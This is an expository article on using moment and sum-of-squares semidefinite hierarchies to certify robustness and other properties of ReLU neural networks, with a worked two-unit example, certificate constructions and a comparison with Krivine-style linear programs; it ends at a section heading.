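# Moment and sum-of-squares hierarchies for neural network verification

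## Network verification as a polynomial optimization problem

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network's output has a stated property for every input in a given set. The property might be that no small change to a photograph makes the network relabel it, or that a controller never issues a command outside a safe range. Moment and sum-of-squares hierarchies are one family of methods for finding such proofs. They come from polynomial optimization, the problem of finding the maximum or minimum of a polynomial over the points that satisfy given polynomial equations and inequalities. They apply to networks because a few quadratic constraints describe the most common type of network exactly. A hierarchy is a sequence of convex problems, each of which yields a guaranteed bound on the network's output. Later problems give bounds at least as tight as earlier ones, but the computation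 needed to solve them grows steeply.

### The worst case over a box

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies a nonlinear activation function to each entry of the result. In a ReLU network, this is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(v) = max(v, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Once training has fixed the weights and biases, the network is a piecewise linear function, and a question about its behaviour has a definite mathematical answer, though it may be hard to find.

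A network that classifies images computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose it labels an image x̄ correctly, and an attacker may then change each pixel by at most ε. The attacker's possible inputs form a box in which every coordinate x lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, here x̄ − ε and x̄ + ε. For each wrong class, define the margin as the score of that class minus the score of the true class. If the largest margin over the box is negative, no allowed change can make the network choose that wrong class. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) poses verification as this maximization, solved once per wrong class. Some authors equivalently minimize the true score minus the wrong one. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026)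 does this and also combines all the wrong classes into a single problem by adding one 0–1 variable per class, since a dataset with a thousand classes would otherwise require 999 separate optimizations for each image.

Testing many inputs is not a substitute for computing the maximum, because the box contains infinitely many points and a network may behave well on the tested ones but fail elsewhere. An attack algorithm that searches the box for a large margin gives only a lower bound on the worst case. A positive margin shows that the network has failed, but if the search finds none, an upper bound is still needed to prove that none exists.

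*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) defines a sound method as one that reports that a property holds only when it does, and a complete method as one that never answers "unknown" and reports only genuine violations. A brute-force search is both sound and complete. Each ReLU is either active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it outputs zero), and once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is linear and the maximum is easy to compute. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. *Reluplex* (2017) presents an algorithm that splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary, and uses it to prove properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each, intended for use on board aircraft. The paper also shows that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so an algorithm that is fast on every network is unlikely to exist.

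Incomplete methods trade the ability to prove every true property for speed. They solve a relaxation, an easier problem whose optimum is guaranteed to lie on the safe side of the original optimum, which for a maximization means above it. A negative upper bound on the margin proves the property, while a positive one is inconclusive. Complete and incomplete methods are both in active use, and verification tools compete every year. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered, on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Each level of a moment or sum-of-squares hierarchy, taken by itself, is a sound and generally incomplete method.

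### Turning ReLU into quadratics

The function max(v, 0) is not a polynomial. Its graph, however, is the solution set of three polynomial constraints. A pair (v, y) satisfies y = ReLU(v) exactly when

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ v,  y(y − v) = 0.

The equation forces y to equal either 0 or v, and the two inequalities force y to be at least as large as both, so y must be the larger one. These constraints therefore describe the ReLU graph exactly. The encoding extends to deep networks by using one variable for each unit and taking the outputs of one layer as the inputs of the next. Smooth activations such as sigmoid and tanh have no exact description of this kind, so the problem instead uses polynomial inequalities that enclose their graphs. The sign function and the derivative of ReLU do have exact encodings, which are useful for other questions about networks.

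The box constraint can also be written as a quadratic inequality, since l ≤ x ≤ u holds exactly when (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0. The product form is more complicated than the two linear inequalities, but it is indispensable in the relaxation.

With a linear objective such as the margin, the verification problem is now a quadratically constrained problem, the simplest nonlinear case of polynomial optimization. Let c be the vector of objective coefficients. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, explain that for networks with one hidden layer, proving that γ is a valid upper bound means proving that the polynomial γ − cᵀy is nonnegative at every point that satisfies the constraints. This formulation allows the use of algebraic tools for polynomials, but Laurent (2008), in *Sums of Squares, Moment Matrices and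 Optimization over Polynomials*, notes that polynomial optimization is NP-hard even when the objective is linear and the constraints are quadratic.

Some ReLU units can be replaced by linear functions before the optimization starts. Simple interval arithmetic propagates the bounds of the input box through the network layer by layer, giving a range for the input v of each ReLU. If the range lies entirely above zero, the unit outputs v, and if it lies entirely below zero, the unit outputs 0. Only units whose range straddles zero need nonlinear constraints.

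### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take two inputs and two hidden units:

F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ both in [−1, 1].

The two units have inputs v₁ = x₁ + x₂ and v₂ = x₁ − x₂ and outputs y₁ and y₂, so F = y₁ + y₂. The true maximum is 2. F is convex, so it attains its maximum at a corner of the box, and its values at the four corners are 2, 2, 0 and 0. F also equals 2 all along the edge x₁ = 1, where any increase in one unit's output is matched by an equal decrease in the other's.

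The usual linear relaxation replaces the bent graph of each ReLU with the triangle around it. The lower sides of the triangle are y ≥ 0 and y ≥ v, and the upper side is the straight line that joins the two ends of the graph. Here v₁ and v₂ both range over [−2, 2], so the upper side is y ≤ v/2 + 1. Adding the two upper sides gives

y₁ + y₂ ≤ (v₁ + v₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The relaxation attains the value 3 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and y₁ = y₂ = 1.5, although each unit in the real network outputs 1 at that input. So the linear bound is 3, which is 50% above the true maximum of 2. The triangles constrain the two units separately, so each output can take the largest value its own triangle allows at that input, regardless of the other output.

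### The first-order relaxation

A semidefinite program (SDP) can take account of both units at once. It maximizes or minimizes a linear function of the entries of a symmetric matrix, subject to linear constraints on the entries and the requirement that the matrix be positive semidefinite. A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite if aᵀMa ≥ 0 for every vector a, or equivalently, if none of its eigenvalues is negative. For a 2×2 matrix with rows (1, m) and (m, s), this means s ≥ m², which always holds when m is the mean of a quantity and s is the mean of its square. SDPs are convex, and Laurent notes that algorithms can solve them to any fixed precision in polynomial time. In practice, interior-point methods solve medium-sized problems efficiently.

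To reach an SDP from the quadratic problem, list the variables together with the constant 1 as a vector, here (1, x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂), and form the matrix P of all products of two entries. Every constraint of the verification problem is linear in the entries of P. If P[x₁y₂] denotes the entry in the place of the product x₁y₂, and similarly for the others, the constraints on the running network become

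- P[yᵢ] ≥ 0 and P[yᵢ] ≥ P[vᵢ] for both units,
- P[yᵢ²] = P[yᵢvᵢ] for both units,
- P[x₁²] ≤ 1 and P[x₂²] ≤ 1, from the box.

So far the problem is unchanged. A matrix of genuine products has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of a single row, and this condition is the only remaining source of difficulty. The first-order relaxation, also called Shor's relaxation, drops it and requires only that P be positive semidefinite, with a 1 in the corner. This is the lowest level of the hierarchy. The relaxation is tight, meaning that its bound equals the true optimum, if and only if it has a rank-one solution. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) use this standard fact in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* to find small networks for which the relaxation is exact.

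For the running network the bound is 1 + √2, about 2.414, and a short argument proves it. Put wᵢ = yᵢ − vᵢ/2. Expanding the square and using yᵢ² = yᵢvᵢ gives wᵢ² = vᵢ²/4. Since v₁ + v₂ = 2x₁, the objective becomes

F = y₁ + y₂ = x₁ + w₁ + w₂.

The same identities hold for the entries of P, because they use only linear combinations of products. When one adds v₁² and v₂² the cross terms cancel, so

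P[w₁²] + P[w₂²] = (P[v₁²] + P[v₂²])/4 = (P[x₁²] + P[x₂²])/2 ≤ 1.

Positive semidefiniteness implies P[w]² ≤ P[w²], the mean-and-square inequality again. Together with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it yields

P[w₁] + P[w₂] ≤ √2 · √(P[w₁²] + P[w₂²]) ≤ √2.

Finally, P[x₁] ≤ 1, so the sum is at most 1 + √2. The box constraints had to be quadratic because, with only the linear inequalities −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, the relaxation would not limit P[x₂²], the w's could grow indefinitely, and the bound would be infinite.

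No smaller bound is available at this level, because some matrix P reaches 1 + √2. Set x₁ = 1, let x₂ be a random number equal to 1 or −1 with equal chance, and hold w₁ and w₂ fixed at 1/√2. Then x₂ has mean 0 and second moment 1, and the averages of all the products form this matrix:

| | 1 | x₁ | x₂ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.207 | 1.207 |
| **x₁** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.207 | 1.207 |
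| **x₂** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **y₁** | 1.207 | 1.207 | 0.5 | 1.707 | 1.207 |
| **y₂** | 1.207 | 1.207 | −0.5 | 1.207 | 1.707 |

The fictitious solution passes every test above and has rank two, but no network behaves this way. When x₂ = −1, the first unit receives 0 and should output 0, but the solution assigns it 0.707. When x₂ = 1, the unit receives 2 and should output 2, but the solution assigns it 1.707. The product y₁(y₁ − v₁) equals 0.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second, so its average is zero. For each network input, a ReLU must output either 0 or the value it receives. The first-order relaxation enforces this only on average, so errors of opposite sign cancel. Higher orders multiply the ReLU equation by further polynomials before averaging, which makes such cancellation harder.

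The maximum of F is 2, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3 and the SDP gives 2.414. Both relaxations are incomplete, meaning that they can fail to prove a true property. The SDP can prove F ≤ 2.5 but the triangle relaxation cannot, and neither can prove F ≤ 2.2, although both properties are true.

### How much the coupling buys

Raghunathan and colleagues used this network, on the box [−ε, ε]², to show that the SDP bound can be smaller than the linear one, and they explain the difference geometrically. A positive semidefinite matrix is a table of dot products, so the relaxation replaces each number with a vector, and the value of a variable is the length of its projection onto a fixed unit vector that represents the constant 1. The equation y(y − v) = 0 makes the vector y perpendicular to y − v, which places y on a sphere centered at v/2. Both spheres in the running network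 depend on the same two input vectors, so the units can no longer vary independently. The remaining slack comes from vectors that are long but have short projections, such as x₂ in the solution above, which has length 1 and projection 0.

For a single ReLU in isolation, the triangle is the tightest convex relaxation, and the first-order SDP can be looser. If v ranges over [−1, 2], then at v = 0 the triangle allows an output of up to 0.667 and the SDP up to 0.707. One can impose both, and Boyer and colleagues include the triangle's upper side as an explicit constraint in their SDP. Adding this constraint does not change the result for the running example, because the fictitious outputs of 1.207 already lie below the triangle's limit of 1.5.

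The advantage of the SDP grows with the number of units. Raghunathan and colleagues considered a hidden layer of m units with d inputs in [−1, 1], random weights of +1 or −1, and the sum of all the units as the objective. The linear bound is always at least md/2, while with high probability the SDP bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. When m = d, the linear bound grows at least as fast as d², and the SDP bound grows no faster than d^1.5.

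Their tests on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, suggest that something similar happens with trained networks. One network had three hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units and was trained against attacks, but without regard to any relaxation. For changes of up to ε = 0.1 per pixel, the SDP failed to certify 18% of 1,000 test images, and the linear relaxation failed on all of them. An attack succeeded on 9%, so the true error lies between 9% and 18%. On another network, trained specifically to do well under the linear relaxation, the SDP failed to certify 20% of images and the linear relaxation 22%. The SDP's large advantage therefore appears on networks trained without verification in mind, which is arguably the case that matters most. The SDP took about 25 minutes per image, and the linear program took about 5.

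The quadratic box constraint applies naturally to the inputs, but in these experiments Raghunathan and colleagues also imposed it on the hidden units, with limits from interval arithmetic. Without the hidden-unit constraints, the SDP left more than 90% of the images uncertified. These constraints recur in later work.

### From Shor's bound to higher orders

The relaxation is much older than its use on networks. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, trace the idea of bounding a quadratic problem with an SDP to Naum Shor. Around 2000, two lines of work extended this single relaxation to a hierarchy. Parrilo (2000), in *Structured semidefinite programs and semialgebraic geometry methods in robustness and optimization*, showed how to search for sums of squares of polynomials by semidefinite programming, and how to use them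 to prove that a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no solution. He presented his method as a generalization of the standard relaxation of quadratic problems, and developed it into an explicit hierarchy in *Semidefinite programming relaxations for semialgebraic problems*. Jean-Bernard Lasserre's 2001 paper started from probability measures and their moments, which are the averages of products of variables. Magron and Wang (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, credit him with the combined moment and sum-of-squares approach that the field now uses.

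Researchers applied these relaxations to neural networks much later. Raghunathan and colleagues first published an SDP bound limited to one hidden layer, then removed that limit with their 2018 relaxation. In 2019 Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues introduced DeepSDP, which works with the dual of the same kind of first-order relaxation. All of this work used the lowest level of the hierarchy. In 2020 Chen and colleagues were the first to go above it, on the related problem of bounding a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. LipOpt, an earlier method for that problem, had used a hierarchy of linear programs. Chen and colleagues used Lasserre's semidefinite hierarchy instead. They found that existing solvers could not handle the full second order even for fairly modest numbers of variables, so they built a variant that needs less computation because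 it applies the second order to small groups of variables.

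## How the moment and sum-of-squares hierarchy works

The first-order relaxation constrains averages of products of two variables, and higher orders constrain averages of longer products. One way to construct these relaxations is to relax the notion of a probability distribution, and the other is to search for an algebraic proof of a bound. Both lead to semidefinite programs, which are duals of each other.

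Let z = (z₁, …, zₙ) be all the variables of a verification problem, both inputs and activations. The task is to maximize a polynomial F(z) subject to inequalities gⱼ(z) ≥ 0 and equations hₖ(z) = 0. In the running example, z = (x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂), F = y₁ + y₂, and the equations are yᵢ(yᵢ − vᵢ) = 0.

### From distributions to pseudo-moments

Maximizing F over the feasible points is equivalent to maximizing the average of F over all probability distributions on those points, because no average can exceed the largest value of F, and a distribution concentrated on a best point attains it. Lasserre (2018), in *The Moment-SOS hierarchy*, starts from this reformulation. It makes the objective linear, since the average of a polynomial is a linear combination of moments, which are the averages of its monomials. For example, the average of 3x₁² − x₁y₂ is three times the average of x₁² minus the average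 of x₁y₂. The difficulty is then entirely in determining which lists of numbers are the moments of a real distribution on the feasible set.

The order-d relaxation replaces that question with conditions that a computer can check. It assigns a number P[m] to every monomial m of degree at most 2d, with P[1] = 1, and extends P to polynomials by linearity. At order 1 these numbers are the entries of the matrix P from the first-order relaxation. They must satisfy the following conditions:

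- P[q²] ≥ 0 for every polynomial q of degree at most d.
- P[gⱼq²] ≥ 0 for every inequality and every q such that gⱼq² has degree at most 2d.
- P[hₖq] = 0 for every equation and every q such that hₖq has degree at most 2d.

The averages of any distribution on the feasible set satisfy all of these conditions, because squares are never negative and, on that set, gⱼ is nonnegative and hₖ is zero. The largest P[F] that the conditions allow is therefore an upper bound on the true maximum. Numbers that meet the conditions are called pseudo-moments, whether or not they come from a distribution. Lasserre credits the term to theoretical computer science.

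### Moment and localizing matrices

The conditions involve infinitely many polynomials q, but a few matrices cover them all. The moment matrix of order d has one row and one column for each monomial of degree at most d, and its entry in row a and column b is P[ab]. If the vector c holds the coefficients of q, then cᵀMc = P[q²], so the first condition holds for every q exactly when the moment matrix M is positive semidefinite. For the two inputs x₁ and x₂ alone, the order-2 matrix is as follows, where each entry stands for the pseudo-moment of the monomial shown:

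| | 1 | x₁ | x₂ | x₁² | x₁x₂ | x₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | x₁ | x₂ | x₁² | x₁x₂ | x₂² |
| **x₁** | x₁ | x₁² | x₁x₂ | x₁³ | x₁²x₂ | x₁x₂² |
| **x₂** | x₂ | x₁x₂ | x₂² | x₁²x₂ | x₁x₂² | x₂³ |
| **x₁²** | x₁² | x₁³ | x₁²x₂ | x₁⁴ | x₁³x₂ | x₁²x₂² |
| **x₁x₂** | x₁x₂ | x₁²x₂ | x₁x₂² | x₁³x₂ | x₁²x₂² | x₁x₂³ |
| **x₂²** | x₂² | x₁x₂² | x₂³ | x₁²x₂² | x₁x₂³ | x₂⁴ |

The upper-left 3×3 corner of the order-2 matrix is the order-1 matrix. Some monomials occur in several places, and those entries must be equal. For example, x₁²x₂² is both x₁² times x₂² and x₁x₂ times itself. These equalities make the order-2 matrix more constrained than an arbitrary positive semidefinite matrix of the same size.

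Each inequality g ≥ 0 has a localizing matrix, whose rows and columns are indexed by the monomials of degree at most d − ⌈deg(g)/2⌉. The entry in row a and column b is P[g·ab]. The second condition holds for g exactly when this matrix is positive semidefinite. At order 1, if g is linear or quadratic, the only such monomial is 1, so the matrix is the single number P[g]. For the box constraint this gives P[1 − x₁²] ≥ 0, as in the first-order relaxation. At order 2, the variables also index rows and columns, which adds requirements such as P[(1 − x₁²)x₂²] ≥ 0.

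The equations change similarly. At order 1, the ReLU equation gives only P[y₁(y₁ − v₁)] = 0. At order 2, the multiplier q can be any polynomial of degree at most 2, including x₂. The fictitious first-order solution fails the condition for q = x₂. Its errors in the ReLU equation, 0.5 at x₂ = −1 and −0.5 at x₂ = 1, average to zero, but multiplying them by x₂ makes both −0.5, so their average is also −0.5.

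### Certificates and Gram matrices

The other construction starts from the bound. To prove F ≤ γ on the feasible set, look for an identity between polynomials,

γ − F = σ₀ + Σⱼ σⱼgⱼ + Σₖ τₖhₖ,

in which σ₀ and every σⱼ are sums of squares and each τₖ is an arbitrary polynomial. At a feasible point the right-hand side is nonnegative, so F ≤ γ there. The multipliers τₖ are free to take either sign because hₖ vanishes on the feasible set. In the order-d relaxation no product on the right may have degree above 2d, and the best bound is the smallest γ for which such an identity exists.

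The bound 1 + √2 for the running network has a certificate of order 1. With wᵢ = yᵢ − vᵢ/2 and hᵢ = yᵢ(yᵢ − vᵢ), it is

1 + √2 − y₁ − y₂ = ½(1 − x₁)² + (1/√2)[(w₁ − 1/√2)² + (w₂ − 1/√2)²]
 + (½ + 1/(2√2))(1 − x₁²) + (1/(2√2))(1 − x₂²) − (1/√2)(h₁ + h₂).

The first line consists of squares. The second line multiplies the two box constraints by positive numbers and the two ReLU equations by a negative number. The inequalities yᵢ ≥ 0 and yᵢ ≥ vᵢ have multiplier zero, so this bound holds without them. At order 1 all the multipliers are constants, like the Lagrange multipliers of constrained optimization. At higher orders they are polynomials, so they can weight a constraint differently in different parts of the feasible set.

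A computer can find such identities because sums of squares correspond to positive semidefinite matrices. Let m be the vector of all monomials of degree at most d. A polynomial σ is a sum of squares of polynomials of degree at most d exactly when σ = mᵀGm for some positive semidefinite matrix G, known as a Gram matrix. An eigenvalue decomposition of G gives the squares explicitly, and conversely a square (cᵀm)² has the Gram matrix ccᵀ. Matching the coefficients of the two sides gives linear equations in the entries of G. With one variable and m = (1, x, x²), the coefficient of x² is G₂₂ + 2G₁₃, because x² arises both as x·x and as 1·x². These equations usually have more than one solution, and the solver searches for one that makes G positive semidefinite. The unknowns of the full problem are γ, one Gram matrix for each sum of squares, and the coefficients of each τₖ, so minimizing γ is a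 semidefinite program.

Restricting the search to sums of squares excludes some nonnegative polynomials, but testing for a sum of squares requires solving only one SDP, while testing nonnegativity is hard in general. The form of the identity comes from a 1993 theorem of Mihai Putinar, which states that if a polynomial is strictly positive on the feasible set, and the constraints satisfy a condition slightly stronger than boundedness, then an identity of this kind exists at some degree. The theorem guarantees that the hierarchy converges under these conditions, though the degree needed may be large.

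### Duality and monotone bounds

Take any certificate of order d and any pseudo-moments of the same order, and apply P to both sides of the identity:

γ − P[F] = P[σ₀] + Σⱼ P[σⱼgⱼ] + Σₖ P[τₖhₖ] ≥ 0.

The conditions that define pseudo-moments make the terms with σ nonnegative and the terms with τ zero, so every certified γ is at least as large as every attainable P[F]. This is weak duality, and so the true maximum is at most the moment bound, which is at most the SOS bound.

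The last two bounds coincide if the feasible set has interior points, as Nie (2011) recalls in *Certifying Convergence of Lasserre's Hierarchy via Flat Truncation*. The feasible set of a ReLU network has none, because the network's equations confine the variables to a lower-dimensional surface. Josz and Henrion (2014), in *Strong duality in Lasserre's hierarchy for polynomial optimization*, proved that the two bounds agree at every order for any bounded feasible set, even one without interior points, provided that one adds a redundant constraint R − ‖z‖² ≥ 0 that places the set in a ball. Interval arithmetic gives a suitable R for a network whose inputs lie in a box.

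Interior-point solvers commonly work on both programs at once and shrink the difference between their values. If a solver stops early, a valid certificate still proves that its γ is an upper bound on the true maximum, even when a smaller γ was possible. Pseudo-moments that are not yet optimal prove no upper bound, since their P[F] may lie below the true maximum.

Raising the order never worsens the bound. On the moment side, if pseudo-moments satisfy the conditions of order d + 1, those of degree at most 2d satisfy the conditions of order d, because the smaller matrices are principal submatrices of the larger ones. The higher order therefore maximizes over a set that is no larger. On the SOS side, a certificate of order d is also a certificate of order d + 1, because the higher order allows higher degrees but does not require them.

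### The running network at order 2

A change of variables makes the second order small enough to work out by hand. Since ReLU(v) is the larger of v and 0, it is the maximum of v(1 + s)/2 over s = 1 and s = −1. Apply this to both units, with a separate sign for each. The halves of v₁ and v₂ add up to x₁, so F is the maximum over s₁ and s₂ of

x₁ + f/2, where f = s₁(x₁ + x₂) + s₂(x₁ − x₂).

Because F is convex, we only need to consider the corners of the box, where x₁ and x₂ are also ±1. The problem is now to maximize x₁ + f/2 over four variables whose squares all equal 1.

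This shortcut relies on both units having positive output weights. With a negative weight, F need not be convex and its maximum may lie away from the corners, so one would need the original ReLU encoding. Some networks already have ±1 variables. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues, 2024) studies binary networks, whose hidden units output only 1 or −1. It encodes a unit with output a and input b by the conditions a² = 1 and ab ≥ 0.

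At order 1 the moment matrix has five rows, for 1, x₁, x₂, s₁ and s₂, and every diagonal entry is 1. When all the squares equal 1, expanding the right-hand side below confirms that

4 − √2·f = (s₁ − (x₁ + x₂)/√2)² + (s₂ − (x₁ − x₂)/√2)².

Hence P[f] ≤ 2√2, and P[x₁] ≤ 1, so the bound is again 1 + √2. It is attained when x₁ is the same unit vector as the constant 1, x₂ is perpendicular to it, and s₁ and s₂ point along x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The dot products of these vectors form a valid order-1 matrix with P[f] = 2√2 ≈ 2.83. No assignment of signs reaches that value, because f is always 2 or −2.

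This last fact is what order 2 can exploit. Expand f² from the four terms s₁x₁, s₁x₂, s₂x₁ and −s₂x₂. Each term squared gives 1, for a total of 4, and the six cross products cancel in pairs:

- (s₁x₁)(s₁x₂) = x₁x₂, while (s₂x₁)(−s₂x₂) = −x₁x₂.
- (s₁x₁)(s₂x₁) = s₁s₂, while (s₁x₂)(−s₂x₂) = −s₁s₂.
- (s₁x₂)(s₂x₁) = s₁s₂x₁x₂, while (s₁x₁)(−s₂x₂) = −s₁s₂x₁x₂.

So f² = 4 at every point. The order-1 matrix has no row for a product such as s₁x₁, so it does not restrict f². The order-2 matrix has these rows, and the same terms cancel in P[f²] because equal monomials have equal pseudo-moments. Therefore P[f²] = 4. Since P[f]² ≤ P[f²], it follows that P[f] ≤ 2.

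The corresponding certificate is

2 − x₁ − f/2 = ½(1 − x₁)² + ⅛(2 − f)².

To check it, expand the two squares separately, using x₁² = 1 and f² = 4:

- ½(1 − x₁)² = ½(1 − 2x₁ + 1) = 1 − x₁.
- ⅛(2 − f)² = ⅛(4 − 4f + 4) = 1 − f/2.

Their sum is the left-hand side, which is never negative, so x₁ + f/2 ≤ 2 and the order-2 bound equals the true maximum. The square (2 − f)² has degree 4, the highest that order 2 allows.

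The identity holds only where the squares equal 1. To turn it into an identity valid for all real numbers, subtract ½(x₁² − 1) + ⅛(f² − 4) from the right-hand side, and write f² − 4 in terms of the four equations:

f² − 4 = (s₁² − 1)(x₁ + x₂)² + (s₂² − 1)(x₁ − x₂)² + 2(1 + s₁s₂)(x₁² − 1) + 2(1 − s₁s₂)(x₂² − 1).

Here the free multipliers are polynomials of degree 2. Software can skip this step by replacing every square with 1 from the start, which also shrinks the matrices. Four variables have 15 monomials of degree at most 2, but the rows of the four squares would duplicate the row of the constant 1. That leaves eleven rows, for the constant, the four variables and the six products of two different variables. The number of unknown pseudo-moments falls from 69 to 15. Even after this reduction, the matrix that closes the gap of 0.414 has more than twice as many rows as the order 1 matrix,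 which has five.

### Recognizing an exact bound

In the running example, order 2 is exact because its bound equals the known true maximum. The maximum is normally unknown, but the moment matrix often shows whether the relaxation is exact. A real distribution concentrated on r points has a moment matrix of rank at most r at every order, so the rank eventually stops growing. Flat truncation is the condition that the rank has already stopped growing. When all constraints have degree at most 2, it requires that for some t ≤ d, with 2t at least the degree of F, the order-t and order-(t − 1) corners of the optimal moment matrix have the same rank r. Constraints of higher degree require comparing orders that are further apart. When t = 1, the condition is that the order-1 matrix has rank one, which is the familiar test for Shor's relaxation.

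If the condition holds, a theorem of Raúl Curto and Lawrence Fialkow shows that the pseudo-moments up to degree 2t are the moments of a real distribution on r feasible points. The average of F over these points equals the relaxation's bound, which is at least the true maximum. Since F cannot exceed the true maximum at any feasible point, it must attain the maximum at all r points, and the bound is exact. The relaxation therefore produces worst-case inputs as well as a bound, and running the network on these inputs checks the result independently. When the objective is a margin and its maximum is positive, these inputs are adversarial examples.

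For r = 1 the optimizer is simply the list of first pseudo-moments P[z₁], …, P[zₙ]. For larger r, Magron and Wang describe an extraction procedure based on eigenvalues, and the running network is small enough to follow it by hand. Equality in the order-2 certificate requires x₁ = 1 and f = 2, which leaves four choices of (x₂, s₁, s₂): (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1), (−1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1). A solution that mixes all four has rank 4 at both order 1 and order 2, so it passes the test. Linear dependencies among the columns of its moment matrix then express products in terms of 1, x₂, s₁ and s₂:

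x₂·x₂ = 1, x₂·s₁ = 1 + x₂ − s₁, x₂·s₂ = −1 + x₂ + s₂.

Together with x₂·1 = x₂, these relations describe multiplication by x₂ as a 4×4 matrix. Its eigenvalues are 1, 1, −1 and −1, which are the values of x₂ at the four optimal points. The worst-case corners are therefore (1, 1) and (1, −1), and F equals 2 at both. The general procedure finds the eigenvalues of a random combination of the multiplication matrices of all the variables, so that different optimal points have different eigenvalues.

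The rank test can fail even when the bound is exact. Interior-point solvers usually return an optimal matrix of the highest possible rank, and Nie points out that such a matrix cannot have a flat truncation if there are infinitely many optimizers. The running network has infinitely many in its original encoding, because F equals 2 along the entire edge x₁ = 1. The test works for the ±1 version because that version has only four optimizers. Such ties are plausible in ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, so failing the rank test is weak evidence that a bound is loose.

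Nie's condition is also easier to satisfy than an older one that compares ranks only at the full order d. In his example of maximizing −x³ on [0, 1], the relaxation is exact from order 2 onward. At the optimum, all pseudo-moments of positive degree must be zero except the one of highest degree, which can be any nonnegative number. A standard solver returned 0.79 for it at order 2. A positive value raises the rank of the full moment matrix, so the older condition fails, but at higher orders Nie's condition can use a smaller corner of the matrix that excludes this entry. Nie proves that, under conditions that hold for almost all choices of coefficients, if the hierarchy reaches the exact value at some order, then every optimal solution of sufficiently high order has a flat truncation.

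Zhang, Nie and Tang (2025), in *Learning Polynomial Activation Functions for Deep Neural Networks*, use the test for training instead of verification. They fix a network's weights and treat the coefficients of its polynomial activation functions as unknowns. In one example with two hidden layers, the rank condition failed at order 1 but held at order 2, and the extracted solution fitted the averaged training data with zero error. The problem had five variables, since the number of unknowns does not grow with the width of the layers. In verification, each unit with an undetermined state adds a variable, so an order-2 relaxation is much harder to solve.

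### Linear programs from products of constraints

Sums of squares are not the only source of certificates. Another family, which goes back to Jean-Louis Krivine in the 1960s, multiplies the constraints by one another. Scale the constraints so that 0 ≤ gⱼ ≤ 1 on the feasible set. Every product of factors gⱼ and 1 − gⱼ is then nonnegative there, and a Krivine certificate writes the bound as

γ − F = Σ c_αβ ∏ⱼ gⱼ^αⱼ (1 − gⱼ)^βⱼ, with every coefficient c_αβ ≥ 0.

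The unknowns are γ and the nonnegative numbers c_αβ. Matching coefficients gives linear equations in these unknowns, so a linear program finds the best γ for products of at most D factors. Krivine's theorem guarantees a certificate for every polynomial that is strictly positive on a bounded feasible set, if the constraint polynomials can generate all others by addition and multiplication. The linear bounds therefore converge to the true maximum as D grows, as Putinar's bounds do when the order grows. *A bounded degree SOS hierarchy for polynomial optimization* (Lasserre, Toh and Yang, 2015) compares the two approaches.

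Products of constraints can be surprisingly effective. In the ±1 form of the running network, each variable lies between −1 and 1, and the factors are (1 + x₁)/2, (1 − x₁)/2 and so on. Products of two factors already prove the exact bound:

2 − x₁ − f/2 = ½[(1 − x₁)(1 + s₁) + (1 − s₁)(1 + x₂) + (1 − x₁)(1 + s₂) + (1 − s₂)(1 − x₂)].

Multiplying out the brackets gives 4 − 2x₁ − f, and half of that is the left-hand side. This linear program uses at most 45 products and proves a bound of 2, while the order-1 SDP gives only 2.414. The order-1 SDP uses each inequality separately, and products of two inequalities become available only at a higher order.

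Krivine certificates are weak when an optimum lies in the interior of the feasible set. For example, the maximum of F(x) = −(x − ½)² on [0, 1] is 0, at x = ½. Every product of powers of x and 1 − x is strictly positive at ½. In an exact certificate, a sum of these products with nonnegative weights would have to vanish there, which forces all the weights to be zero. So no linear program in the hierarchy is exact. For even D the bound is 1/(4(D − 1)), or 0.25 with two factors and 0.028 with ten. The SOS certificate is exact at order 1, since 0 − F is the square (x − ½)².

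Lasserre and colleagues report that this failure affects most convex problems, and that the linear programs also become numerically ill-conditioned. The SOS hierarchy, by contrast, is exact at its first step for a large class of convex problems. However, linear programming software could solve sparse instances with millions of variables and constraints in 2015, far more than SDP solvers could handle. The theoretical comparison is less clear than these examples might suggest. *Degree Bounds for Positivstellensätze of general semialgebraic sets* (2026) proves a bound on the degree needed by an extended version of the product certificates. This bound depends on a constant of the problem in the same way as the corresponding bound for Putinar's certificates.

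Both kinds of certificate have been applied to networks. Chen and colleagues classify LipOpt as a Krivine method, the robustness relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues as Shor's, and their own method as Putinar's. Lasserre and colleagues combine the two kinds by adding one sum of squares of fixed degree to a Krivine certificate. The matrix then stays the same size as the number of factors in the products grows. On nonconvex quadratic problems with 40 to 100 variables, where their standard SOS software could run only the first order, the mixed hierarchy gave better bounds in reasonable time.

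## When the bounds become exact, and what no fixed order can do

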